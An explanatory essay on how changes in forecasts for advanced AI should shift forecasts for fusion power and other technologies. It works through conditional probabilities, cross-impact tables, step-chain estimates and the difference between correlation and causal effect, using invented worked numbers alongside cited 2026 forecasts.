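# How a forecast of when advanced AI arrives should change forecasts for fusion power, cancer treatment and spaceflight

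## What is being forecast, and why the dates may be connected

A technology forecast estimates when a new technology will exist and how certain that date is. Forecasters usually consider one technology at a time. This is harder to justify now that AI systems do part of the research that other technologies depend on, because new information about AI may also change the forecasts for fusion reactors, cancer treatments and spacecraft.

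Suppose a forecaster expects commercial fusion power around 2040. In November 2026, they read that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, has changed his central estimate for when an AI will be able to replace a company's human AI researchers. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes the old estimate as about 2030 and the new one as 2027. If the forecaster has learned nothing new about fusion itself, should they still change their fusion estimate?

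If fusion power depended only on AI, its forecast date would move from 2040 to 2037, and if AI made no difference, the date would stay at 2040. Most technologies presumably fall somewhere in between. A reactor, for example, needs design work that AI might do quickly, but also concrete that would take just as long to set. To find out where fusion falls, the forecaster has to be more exact about what "around 2040" meant.

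### Arrival dates, medians and conditional forecasts

"Commercial fusion" is too vague to forecast, because two people could disagree about whether it had happened. A milestone is a precisely defined event, such as the first fusion plant selling electricity to a grid, and its arrival date is the date on which that event occurs. Nobody knows the arrival date in advance, so a forecast spreads probability over many years. The forecaster in the example might give a 10 percent chance that the plant sells power by 2032, 25 percent by 2035, 50 percent by 2040 and 75 percent by 2050, which leaves 25 percent for later dates and for never. (These numbers are invented.)

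The median is the date by which the running total reaches one half, here 2040. It need not be the most likely year, and it leaves out most of the forecast. Another forecaster could have the same median and be nearly certain of a date between 2038 and 2042. News can also change the early years a good deal while barely moving the median. If the chance of fusion by 2032 rose from 10 to 20 percent, an investor in gas turbines would care, even if the median only moved up to 2039.

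A conditional forecast is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. Our forecaster might put the chance of fusion by 2040 at 65 percent if AI can do most of the intellectual work of research by 2030, and at 45 percent if it cannot. The gap between the two numbers measures how much the fusion forecast depends on AI. If they were equal, news about AI would not change the fusion forecast. The overall figure of 50 percent is their average, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each condition is. The baseline forecast, made before the news, therefore already includes a view about AI, even if the forecaster never wrote it down.

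Some forecasters already publish conditional forecasts. Metaculus, an online platform that pools its members' predictions, has a family of questions about the world five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence. In late October 2026, its members expected the world economy to be growing by 7.4 percent a year at that point, more than double the usual rate, but gave only a 4.5 percent chance that anyone would have uploaded a human mind to a computer by then. These members expect AI to speed up the economy a great deal and still leave at least one very hard technology out of reach for years, though few people answered (35 on growth, 85 on uploading), so the numbers deserve little weight.

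*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, calls for more forecasts in this form because a bare 20 percent chance of some event gives a decision-maker little guidance on what to do. A set of conditional forecasts shows how that chance changes with circumstances.

### What counts as advanced AI

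In the condition "if advanced AI arrives by 2030," the term "advanced AI" is as vague as "commercial fusion" until someone defines it, and forecasters define it in very different ways.

The narrowest definition in common use covers only software. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the term Automated Coder for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar test to research. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists once a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. In the fusion forecaster's news, this milestone moved from 2030 to 2027. The same group's broadest term is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually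 all cognitive tasks.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the most familiar term, but its meaning is the least settled. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in a survey of definitions by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories. Legg expects full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI.

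The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people with strong forecasting records, uses a stricter wording. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. The panel also forecasts a "rapid AI progress" scenario, which describes a whole state of the world. In the wording the Institute used when the panel began in 2025, AI compresses years of research into days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. A cancer forecast conditioned on that scenario therefore assumes much of what it is meant to predict.

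Here, "transformative AI" means AI that can do most of the intellectual work of research, because that is the useful threshold for forecasting other technologies. Other writers reserve the phrase for AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. That usage has the same flaw as the rapid scenario, because it makes fast technical progress part of the definition.

The choice of definition matters a great deal for fusion. An Automated Coder would help with simulations and control software, but not with most of the project. Top-Expert-Dominating AI could also take on reactor design, data analysis and licensing paperwork, but it would not do physical work such as welding a vacuum vessel. Only a definition that includes physical work covers construction, and forecasters put that much further off. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median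 date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for full automation of labor, which also requires employers to adopt the machines, was 69 years later, in 2116.

A forecaster can also go wrong by treating news about one kind of AI as news about another. The forecaster's news concerned AI that is superhuman at AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that evidence of faster AI research is no evidence that such a system would soon match experts in every other field. People with later timelines generally think outside limits, such as the need to collect data in those other fields, will slow that progress. If they are right, moving the date of the automated AI researcher by three years might move the date of an AI that could help design a reactor by only a year or two. Lifland and colleagues think expertise in other fields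 will follow quickly. A fusion forecaster has to take some position on this before doing any arithmetic about fusion.

### Where AI timelines stand in late 2026

In an interview reported by The Decoder, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent. The table gives other forecasts, all made in 2026.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2050 |
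| Forecasting Research Institute panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | Median 2047 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | Median September 2027 |
| Metaculus | October 2026 | General AI | Median November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |

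The expert panel's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. In Wave 8, the survey that the Institute ran from April 20 to May 11, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of that happening. If it did, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that AGI would come by 2039 and a 75 percent chance that it would come by 2065. Without the assumption, the median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5 percent. A straight line between the panel's points at 2050 (50 percent) and 2065 (75 percent) puts that year at about 2057. Similarly, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25, or 20 percent. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from two different questions. The panel was also forecasting the year in which most panelists would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than the year it arrives.

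The panel may be underestimating the speed of AI progress. In the same survey, its experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, succeeding four times out of five. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic. These errors suggest adjusting longer-range forecasts toward faster progress, though they do not show that forecasts for 2050 are wrong.

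The Metaculus medians also have wide margins. For general AI, the platform gave a median of November 2030 and a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Its members made those forecasts before the events of November.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved the most, and in both directions. Around the start of 2026 the group's new model put full automation of coding about three years later than its previous model had. In April Kokotajlo (2026), the group's director, moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. They had concluded that the length of software task an AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months, faster than they had thought. In August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. On November 10 the dates jumped earlier again. A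 forecaster who had shifted the date for fusion with each of these revisions would have moved it later in January and earlier three times since, without any news from a fusion laboratory.

The main cause of the November jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They estimated that since October 2025 the company's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive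 forecast, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by that date at under 4 percent.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so nobody else can properly check the estimate. Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, which, rather than AI, would explain part of the acceleration. Mowshowitz thinks the dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028.

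The November forecast is also conditional, since it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development. That could prove wrong, because on September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The three-year shift that a fusion forecaster would use is therefore one group's revision, for one kind of AI, and it assumes no slowdown. There is more evidence that forecasts have moved earlier than that they have moved by three years. Sarma and colleagues found that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted toward earlier dates.

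### What AI already does in research

There is now some evidence that AI could bring other technologies forward. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November 2026 that produced a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since the nineteenth century, and a candidate theory of quantum gravity. People still chose the problems, supplied the first strategies and had to interpret the results. METR describes a similar pattern at Anthropic, where most of the acceleration came from staff who used AI as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

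Mathematics and software suit AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI. In that data, AI managed much shorter tasks on real research work, which is messier than a benchmark, than the influential forecasts imply, and the gap was widening. Fusion research is messier still, and it also requires building and running a physical machine.

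Two questions therefore need answers before news about AI can change the forecast date for fusion. The first is how far the 2040 date should move, given how much of the remaining work AI could shorten and by how much. The second is whether AI speeds up research dependably enough, outside the fields where it has done best, to justify moving the date at all.

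## Calculating the change from conditional probabilities

Three probabilities are enough to work out how far news about AI should move the fusion forecast. Let p be the chance that transformative AI comes early, for example by the end of 2031. Let a be the chance that a fusion plant sells electricity by 2036 if AI does come early, and b the chance that it does so if AI does not. As in the earlier example, the overall chance of fusion by 2036 is the weighted average of the two:

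P(fusion by 2036) = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Suppose the forecaster starts with p at 30 percent, a at 45 percent and b at 25 percent. These numbers are invented too. Out of 1,000 possible futures, AI comes early in 300, and 45 percent of those, or 135, have a fusion plant by 2036. Of the other 700, 25 percent, or 175, also have one. That makes 310 futures with fusion, or 31 percent.

Now news about AI raises p to 50 percent. The two groups have 500 futures each, with 225 and 125 fusion plants, so the chance of fusion rises to 35 percent. Subtracting the old forecast from the new one gives a shortcut, where p′ is the new value of p:

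Change = (p′ − p)(a − b) = 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4 points

A 20-point jump in the AI forecast raises the fusion forecast by only 4 points. The jump moves 200 of the 1,000 futures from the group without early AI to the group with it. Of those 200, 50 would have had fusion by 2036 anyway, and early AI raises that number to 90. Even if the forecaster became certain of early AI, the chance of fusion by 2036 would only rise to 45 percent. In the fusion forecast from the previous section, the running total grows by about 5 points a year between 2035 and 2040, so 4 points correspond to about ten months.

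A change that is small in percentage points can still be large in proportion. If a were 10 percent and b were 2 percent, as they might be for a very early date, the same news would raise the forecast from 4.4 to 6 percent, an increase of more than a third.

### When the news changes a and b as well

Philosophers call this calculation Jeffrey conditioning, after Richard Jeffrey. The usual Bayesian rule applies when someone becomes certain of a new fact, while Jeffrey's rule covers evidence that only makes something more likely. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a gambler knows that the racehorse Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. The gambler sees dark clouds, thinks mud more likely, and so gives Mudrunner a better chance of winning. The clouds don't affect how well the horse runs in mud or on dry ground.

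The shortcut depends on that last condition, which Bradley's *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) calls Rigidity. The news may change p, but it must not change a or b. AI news often breaks this condition. Suppose an AI system designs a new magnet for a fusion reactor, and the magnet works in tests. The forecaster might again raise p from 30 to 50 percent. But the magnet also shows that AI is more useful to fusion than the forecaster thought, so a rises from 45 to 55 percent. And engineers can use the magnet even if AI makes no further progress, so b rises from 25 to 27 percent. The new forecast is 41 percent, an increase of 10 points, of which the shortcut accounts for only 4.

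A less obvious failure comes from dividing the future into just two cases. "Early AI" covers both 2027 and 2031, but AI that arrives in 2027 has four more years to help with fusion. The forecaster can deal with this by using three periods:

| Transformative AI arrives | Chance before news | Chance after news | Fusion by 2036 in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2028 | 10% | 30% | 55% |
| 2029–2031 | 20% | 20% | 40% |
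| Later or never | 70% | 50% | 25% |

Before the news, these numbers still give a fusion forecast of 31 percent, and a, the average for the two early periods, is still 45 percent. After the news, p is again 50 percent, but the forecast is 37 percent instead of 35. The news added probability only to the earliest period, which raised a to 49 percent even though the chance of fusion given AI's arrival in any single period stayed the same. The AI Futures Project's November revision was this kind of change, since it moved a central estimate from 2030 to 2027. For such a revision, the forecaster should split the AI dates into at least three periods, multiply the change in each period's probability by the chance of fusion if AI arrives in that period, and add up the results.

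Recording why p changed is also useful, because Jeffrey's rule has trouble when someone later discovers that the evidence was bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who sees a reddish jelly bean and becomes more confident that it is red. The person should lose some of that confidence on learning that the lighting is deceptive. But the lighting had no bearing on the bean's color before the person looked, and the rule wrongly keeps it irrelevant afterward. Similarly, a forecaster may raise p because of a benchmark score and then learn that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. The forecaster then has to undo both the change to p and the resulting change to the fusion forecast.

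### What fusion news means for AI forecasts

If AI news bears on fusion, fusion news also bears on AI. In the original example, 310 of the 1,000 futures had a fusion plant by 2036, and AI had come early in 135 of those. Bayes' rule is the same calculation in symbols:

P(early AI, given fusion by 2036) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b) = 0.135 / 0.31 ≈ 44%

Learning today that fusion will succeed by 2036 should therefore raise the estimated chance of early AI from 30 to 44 percent, and learning that it won't should lower the estimate to 24 percent.

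By 2036 everyone will know whether AI came by 2031, so useful evidence would have to come sooner. For example, a fusion company might meet a difficult engineering target in 2028, years ahead of schedule. If that success were twice as likely in futures where AI comes early, the odds of early AI would double from 30:70 to 60:70, a probability of 46 percent. If the company had made little use of AI, its success would be much weaker evidence about when AI will arrive. It might also bring a and b closer together, because fusion would seem to depend less on AI.

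### When the baseline already includes AI

The baseline of 31 percent already includes a 30 percent chance of early AI. Suppose a forecaster forgets this and treats 31 percent as the forecast for a world without early AI. Early AI is now 50 percent likely and would add 20 points, so the forecaster adds 10 points and gets 41 percent. The correct forecast is 35 percent. The extra 6 points come from counting the original 30 percent chance of a 20-point benefit twice.

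This is easy to do with somebody else's forecast, because forecasters rarely state what they assume about AI. The best remedy is to ask the author for a and b. If that is impossible, the forecast's method gives some clues about its assumptions. A forecast that extrapolates from how long past reactors took to build probably includes very little help from AI, because past projects had very little. An expert survey or a prediction market includes whatever its participants expected from AI when they answered or traded. If a market has had a week to react to the AI news, its price may already include the news's full effect, in which case the forecaster should add nothing.

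When a and b are available, the forecaster can also calculate which AI forecast the baseline contains:

p = (baseline − b) / (a − b)

In the previous section, the forecaster put fusion by 2040 at 50 percent overall, at 65 percent if transformative AI came by 2030 and at 45 percent if it did not. Those numbers are consistent only if the chance of transformative AI by 2030 is 25 percent. If the forecaster puts that chance at 40 percent, the two conditional forecasts imply 53 percent overall, so at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

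### Which comes first is a different question

Many published comparisons of AI and fusion only cover which will come first. An old snapshot of Manifold's play-money prediction market *Will we get AGI before we get fusion reactors?* shows a 56 percent chance that AGI comes first. To count, a fusion reactor must run for at least 24 hours while producing at least as much electricity as it uses.

The 56 percent chance that AI arrives before fusion doesn't measure how much fusion depends on AI, as two imaginary worlds with that same chance show. In the first world, fusion's arrival doesn't depend on AI, so moving AI three years earlier raises the chance that AI comes first but leaves the fusion forecast unchanged. In the second world, one wave of investment drives both technologies, and fusion arrives either three years after AI (a 56 percent chance) or three years before it (44 percent). If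 AI moves three years earlier in this world, fusion does too, and the chance that AI comes first is still 56 percent.

Also knowing the separate odds of AGI and fusion does not settle how AGI would change the chance of fusion. An old snapshot of Manifold's *Will we get fusion reactors before 2035?* gives a 74 percent chance of AGI before 2035, and the related market gives a 50 percent chance of a fusion reactor by then. Both could happen in as few as 24 or as many as 50 of 100 futures, so the chance of fusion given AGI could be anywhere from 32 to 68 percent. At the low end, AGI would make fusion much less likely. At 50 percent it would make no difference, and at the high end fusion would never happen without it. All of these are compatible with the 56 percent.

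An older argument is that AGI is at least as far away as commercial fusion. Its premises are that scientists understand the physics of fusion, have a reactor design they expect to work, and have an international consortium with tens of billions of dollars to build it, while AGI has no agreed theory, no accepted design and much smaller projects. The funding comparison is badly out of date, but even if every premise were true, the argument would only be about which arrives first. Someone could accept it and still think that AGI, whenever it arrived, would cut ten years off the remaining work on fusion.

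The chance that both technologies arrive by a certain date is more useful than their order, because dividing it by the chance of AI by that date gives *a*, the chance of the other technology given AI. Another Manifold market comes close to providing this joint chance. An old snapshot of it shows a 30 percent chance that AGI, fusion with a net energy gain and useful quantum computers will all exist before 2040. Because the market also requires quantum computers, that number alone is not enough to work out the link between AI and fusion.

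A conditional question may also give only one of the two conditional probabilities the formula needs. Metaculus' *By five years after AGI, will nuclear fusion provide >10% of the world's energy?* (2024) is about a world in which AGI has arrived, and it has no companion question about a world without AGI.

### Several technologies at once

A forecaster who follows AI, fusion and spaceflight has to consider links between every pair. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed a method for this in 1966, and *Cross-Impact Method* (Gordon, 1994) describes it in detail. Their first version was a card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card showed a possible event and its probability. Players rolled a 20-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they changed the probabilities of other events as instructed on the back of the card.

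Analysts now put the same information in a table. In this invented example, each row shows what the other probabilities become if the event on the left happens.

| If this happens | Baseline | AI by 2031 | Fusion by 2036 | Mars landing by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2031 | 30% | – | 45% | 25% |
| Fusion plant by 2036 | 31% | 44% | – | 19% |
| People land on Mars by 2036 | 18% | 42% | 33% | – |

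The baseline for Mars implies a 15 percent chance of a landing without early AI. If p rises from 30 to 50 percent, the Mars forecast rises by 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 points, and the fusion forecast rises by 4 points. The table also links fusion and Mars, although in this example neither helps the other. Learning of a Mars landing would raise the fusion forecast from 31 to 33 percent only because the landing is evidence that AI came early.

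The numbers in such a table must be coherent, meaning they could all be right together. Gordon gives a simple check, which catches only the worst errors. If one event has a 50 percent chance and another a 60 percent chance, they must happen together in at least 10 of 100 futures, so the chance of the first given the second must lie between 17 and 83 percent. In one of Gordon's sample tables, event 1 has a 25 percent chance and event 2 a 40 percent chance. Event 2 has a 50 percent chance if event 1 happens, and event 1 has a 60 percent chance if event 2 happens. Both conditional probabilities pass the check, but the first implies that the events happen together 12.5 percent of the time (0.25 × 0.50), and the second implies 24 percent (0.40 × 0.60). If these are ordinary probabilities, they cannot all be right. The Millennium Project's *Futures Polygon* warns in a footnote that most methods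 of this type produce incoherent probabilities, and mentions a procedure Norman Dalkey proposed in 1972 for finding and repairing them.

With a large table, analysts usually have a computer run a simulation thousands of times. In each run, the program picks an event at random, decides by chance whether it happens, adjusts the odds of the others, and repeats until it has settled them all. This method can understate the effect of one event on another. In Gordon's example from the chemical industry, experts gave a 20 percent chance that returns on conventional research would decline, but only 5 percent if computers took over much of chemical research. When Gordon made the computer event certain, the chance of declining returns should have dropped to 5 percent, but the program gave 13 percent. This is probably because the order is random, so about half the time the program settles the question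 of returns before it reaches the computer event and can't apply the adjustment. The other results in Gordon's tests also fall about halfway between the original and conditional probabilities. A simulation of AI's effect on other technologies should therefore settle AI first, or it may miss about half of the effect.

Gordon acknowledges other weaknesses. Ten events require 90 conditional judgments and 40 events require 1,560, which is enough to tire the experts. The tables cover only pairs of events, so they miss cases where fusion needs both AI and, for example, a cheaper superconductor. Nobody had shown that people judge conditional probabilities better than ordinary ones. Double counting is a problem here too, because some analysts ask experts for probabilities that already take the other events into account. Only probabilities judged in isolation need the full adjustment.

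Conditional pairs apply the same idea on a much smaller scale. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* uses the example of whether Alphabet's market value will fall below $1 trillion. Forecasters thought this 56 percent likely if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5 percent market share, and 44 percent likely if it did not. These are a and b, so a 10-point increase in the chance that Bing reaches that share should raise the chance of Alphabet's decline by 1.2 points. Metaculus points out that two people can agree on the chances of both events and still disagree about how they are connected, and a conditional pair makes that disagreement visible.

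Metaculus scores only the half of the pair whose condition comes true. If AI comes early, forecasters will get some evidence about how good their a was, but none about b. The only way to judge b is by the same forecasters' record across many pairs, which the *Conditional Cup* (2023) began to build with about 60 questions over 14 months. Metaculus also lets forecasters give a range of dates or values for each half, which suits arrival dates better than a single deadline. The condition must still be a yes-or-no question, so a forecaster who wants to consider several periods for AI's arrival needs several pairs.

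Neither method helps much with choosing which events to ask about. Conditional trees, a method from the Forecasting Research Institute, start from one distant outcome and work back to earlier events that would change its probability. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method by interviewing 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the interviews into 75 questions and asked 8 superforecasters how much the answer to each would change their minds.

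The questions were ranked by value of information, which depends on how much each answer would change the forecast and how likely that answer is. In the fusion example, there is a 30 percent chance of learning that AI will come early, which would raise the forecast by 14 points, and a 70 percent chance of learning that it will not, which would lower the forecast by 6 points. Weighting each change by its probability gives an expected movement of 8.4 points. If early AI had only a 3 percent chance, the same 20-point gap between the two conditional forecasts would give an expected movement of just over 1 point, and the question would hardly be worth asking.

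Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms. The size of that advantage is very uncertain because there were only eight forecasters, some of whom spent less than a minute on a question. Even the most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, reduced uncertainty about extinction by only about 6 percent. Any single piece of AI news will probably not reduce uncertainty about fusion much either. McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in the trees to be causal, so a large gap between a and b in a tree does not show that AI causes the gap.

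### Multiplying a chain of steps

Forecasters often estimate a or b by breaking a project into steps and multiplying their probabilities. This is valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Success in the first step may be a sign of good funding and talented staff, which would also help with the others. If the first step has a 50 percent chance, the second has a 70 percent chance once the first succeeds, and the third has an 80 percent chance once both have succeeded, the project has a 28 percent chance. If each step has a 50 percent chance on its own, multiplying those chances would give only 12.5 percent.

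The best-known dispute over this method concerns AI itself. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimated the chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. It multiplied the probabilities of ten requirements, including suitable algorithms (60 percent), low enough running costs (16 percent), cheap and capable robots (60 percent), a huge expansion of chip and power production (46 percent), and no derailment by war (70 percent). The result was 0.4 percent. The expert panel's forecast from spring 2026 implies about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, although its definition of AGI leaves out physical work.

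Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, and they answered two objections in advance. The first was that they had used unconditional probabilities. They replied that their numbers for chip factories and cheap computing were well above what they would otherwise have given, because a world close to AGI would invest much more. They had also raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation for the same reason. The second objection was that they had ignored other routes to AGI, and they replied that their steps were general enough to cover almost any route.

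Critics replied that many of the ten were not really requirements, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a clever enough AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to giving the sum of five random quantities a 1 in 32 chance of being above average, on the assumption that all five must be above average. The real chance is 1 in 2, since a high value for one can offset a low value for another. The authors repeated that their probabilities were conditional, and explained that the 70 percent for war was the chance that no war would delay AGI past 2043, not the chance of peace.

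That answers the objection about war but not the one about trade-offs. Careful conditioning cannot correct an estimate that includes unnecessary steps. Both sides agreed that much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would improve itself. If it improves itself quickly, one success makes all the later steps much easier, and the paper's probabilities for those steps are too low.

In fusion, the same mistake would understate AI's importance. Suppose a fusion plant by 2036 needs four things to go well: the physics, the materials, the money and the license. Without early AI, each has a 71 percent chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, which gives 25 percent overall, the b from the start of the section. If early AI helps quite modestly at every step, raising each chance to 82 percent, the result is 45 percent, which is a. A forecaster who counts AI's help only in the physics step would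 get 29 percent for a, and the jump in p from 30 to 50 percent would then move the fusion forecast by less than 1 point instead of 4.

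## Separating what AI would cause from what only happens alongside it

In the previous section, fusion by 2036 had a 45 percent chance if AI came early and a 25 percent chance if it did not. Early AI might cause none of that 20-point gap. Suppose AI and fusion both depend on whether investors have plenty of money for new technology, and neither affects the other. The numbers are again invented.

| | Chance | AI by 2031 | Fusion by 2036 |
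|---|---|---|---|
| Investment boom | 40% | 60% | 52% |
| No boom | 60% | 10% | 17% |

Out of 1,000 futures, 400 have a boom. AI comes early in 240 of those, and about 125 of the 240 also have a fusion plant. In the 600 futures without a boom, AI comes early in 60, and about 10 of the 60 have a fusion plant. So 135 of the 300 futures with early AI have a fusion plant (45 percent), compared with 175 of the other 700 (25 percent). These are the same a and b as before, but here AI has no effect on fusion. During a boom, the chance of fusion is 52 percent whether or not AI comes early.

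A diagram of this world would have arrows from the boom to AI and to fusion, but none between AI and fusion. If someone could make AI arrive early and change nothing else, the chance of fusion would stay at 31 percent. Statisticians write this quantity as P(fusion | do(early AI)), where "do" means someone intervenes. The ordinary conditional probability, P(fusion | early AI), is 45 percent, because if AI arrives early, there was probably a boom.

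The blogger Dynomight gives a medical example in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. People with high levels of vitamin D are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials, which remove those differences, suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death a little. A life insurer can use the 56 percent figure, but someone deciding whether to take the vitamin needs the trial results. Similarly, a forecaster may want only the correlation between AI and fusion, but a funder who hopes to get fusion sooner by paying for AI needs to know the effect of AI on fusion.

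### The links between AI and other technologies

AI would bring other technologies forward most directly by doing some of the research. How much sooner they arrive depends on how good the AI is and how hard each technology is to develop. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, argues that people have thought hard about the first factor and very little about the second. Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems would far surpass human experts soon after automating AI research, but it is less sure that they would then need only a year or two to invent things like near-light-speed spacecraft. It knows of one public study that fixes the assumptions about AI and then works out how fast a particular technology could grow. In that study, Damon Binder found that an economy with abundant robot labor could double a simple solar power system in weeks. If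 Binder is right, AI could also hold fusion back by making its electricity unnecessary.

Shared causes also produce a positive correlation between early AI and early fusion, without either affecting the other. Abundant capital is one such cause. Cheap computing power is another, since it helps companies train AI models and physicists simulate plasmas. Political stability is a third, because a major war could cut off the supply of chips for AI and specialized parts for reactors.

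AI's demand for electricity has a real, positive effect on fusion, because data centers need power and their owners may pay for new ways to generate it. Plans to put data centers in orbit could bring money to rocket companies in the same way, but cancer research gets no similar benefit. Both effects come from building AI rather than from anything AI discovers, so they can start years before transformative AI arrives and continue even if it never does.

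AI also competes with other fields for money, workers and materials, which tends to delay them. According to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), AI companies' share of the world's venture capital doubled from 30 percent in 2022. This does not show that AI reduced other companies' funding, since some of the money might never have gone to them. The economist Dambisa Moyo warns in *¿Está la IA desplazando a otras inversiones?* that AI could deprive biotechnology of investment. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that venture capitalists had funded 25 percent fewer rounds for American biotechnology companies than a year earlier, but it linked the decline to federal policies such as drug-pricing reform.

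The economist Paul Krugman, in *AI Versus Everything Else*, thinks the competition is already severe. Since the start of 2023, American business investment in technology has risen as a share of the economy while other business investment has fallen, and Krugman blames AI spending for pushing up interest rates. During the technology boom of the 1990s, other investment rose too, largely because foreign investors supplied the extra money. Goldman Sachs finds a much smaller effect. *Goldman Sachs warnt vor Verdrängungseffekten durch KI-Investitionen*, a German news report from August 2026, puts the bank's estimate at about $50 billion of additional displaced investment in 2026, compared with almost $600 billion of AI investment in the United States. The bank also notes that data-center construction grew just as a wave of subsidized factory building was ending, so AI probably did not cause all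 of the decline elsewhere. Researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found that business investment grew faster in countries better prepared for AI, according to Al Bayan's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يمتص الموارد ببطء*. This is also only a correlation, because such countries may have attracted investors for other reasons.

The delay from competition is therefore probably small for most fields so far. Fusion may be more exposed, because higher interest rates do more harm to long-lived assets such as buildings than to AI chips, which lose their value quickly. A fusion company gets a larger market for electricity in return, but a cancer laboratory that loses funding has to wait until AI is good enough to help with its research.

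Finally, early AI could lead to a catastrophe that delays everything. Suppose early AI gives fusion a 50 percent chance by 2036 if there is no disaster, but also brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster that permanently ends the work. Then a, the overall chance of fusion by 2036 given early AI, is 0.9 × 50, or 45 percent. The same risk matters more for later dates, when most projects would have succeeded without AI. If the chance of fusion by 2060 is 80 percent without early AI and 85 percent with early AI and no disaster, including the risk of disaster lowers the 85 percent to about 77. Early AI would then make fusion more likely by 2036 but less likely by 2060.

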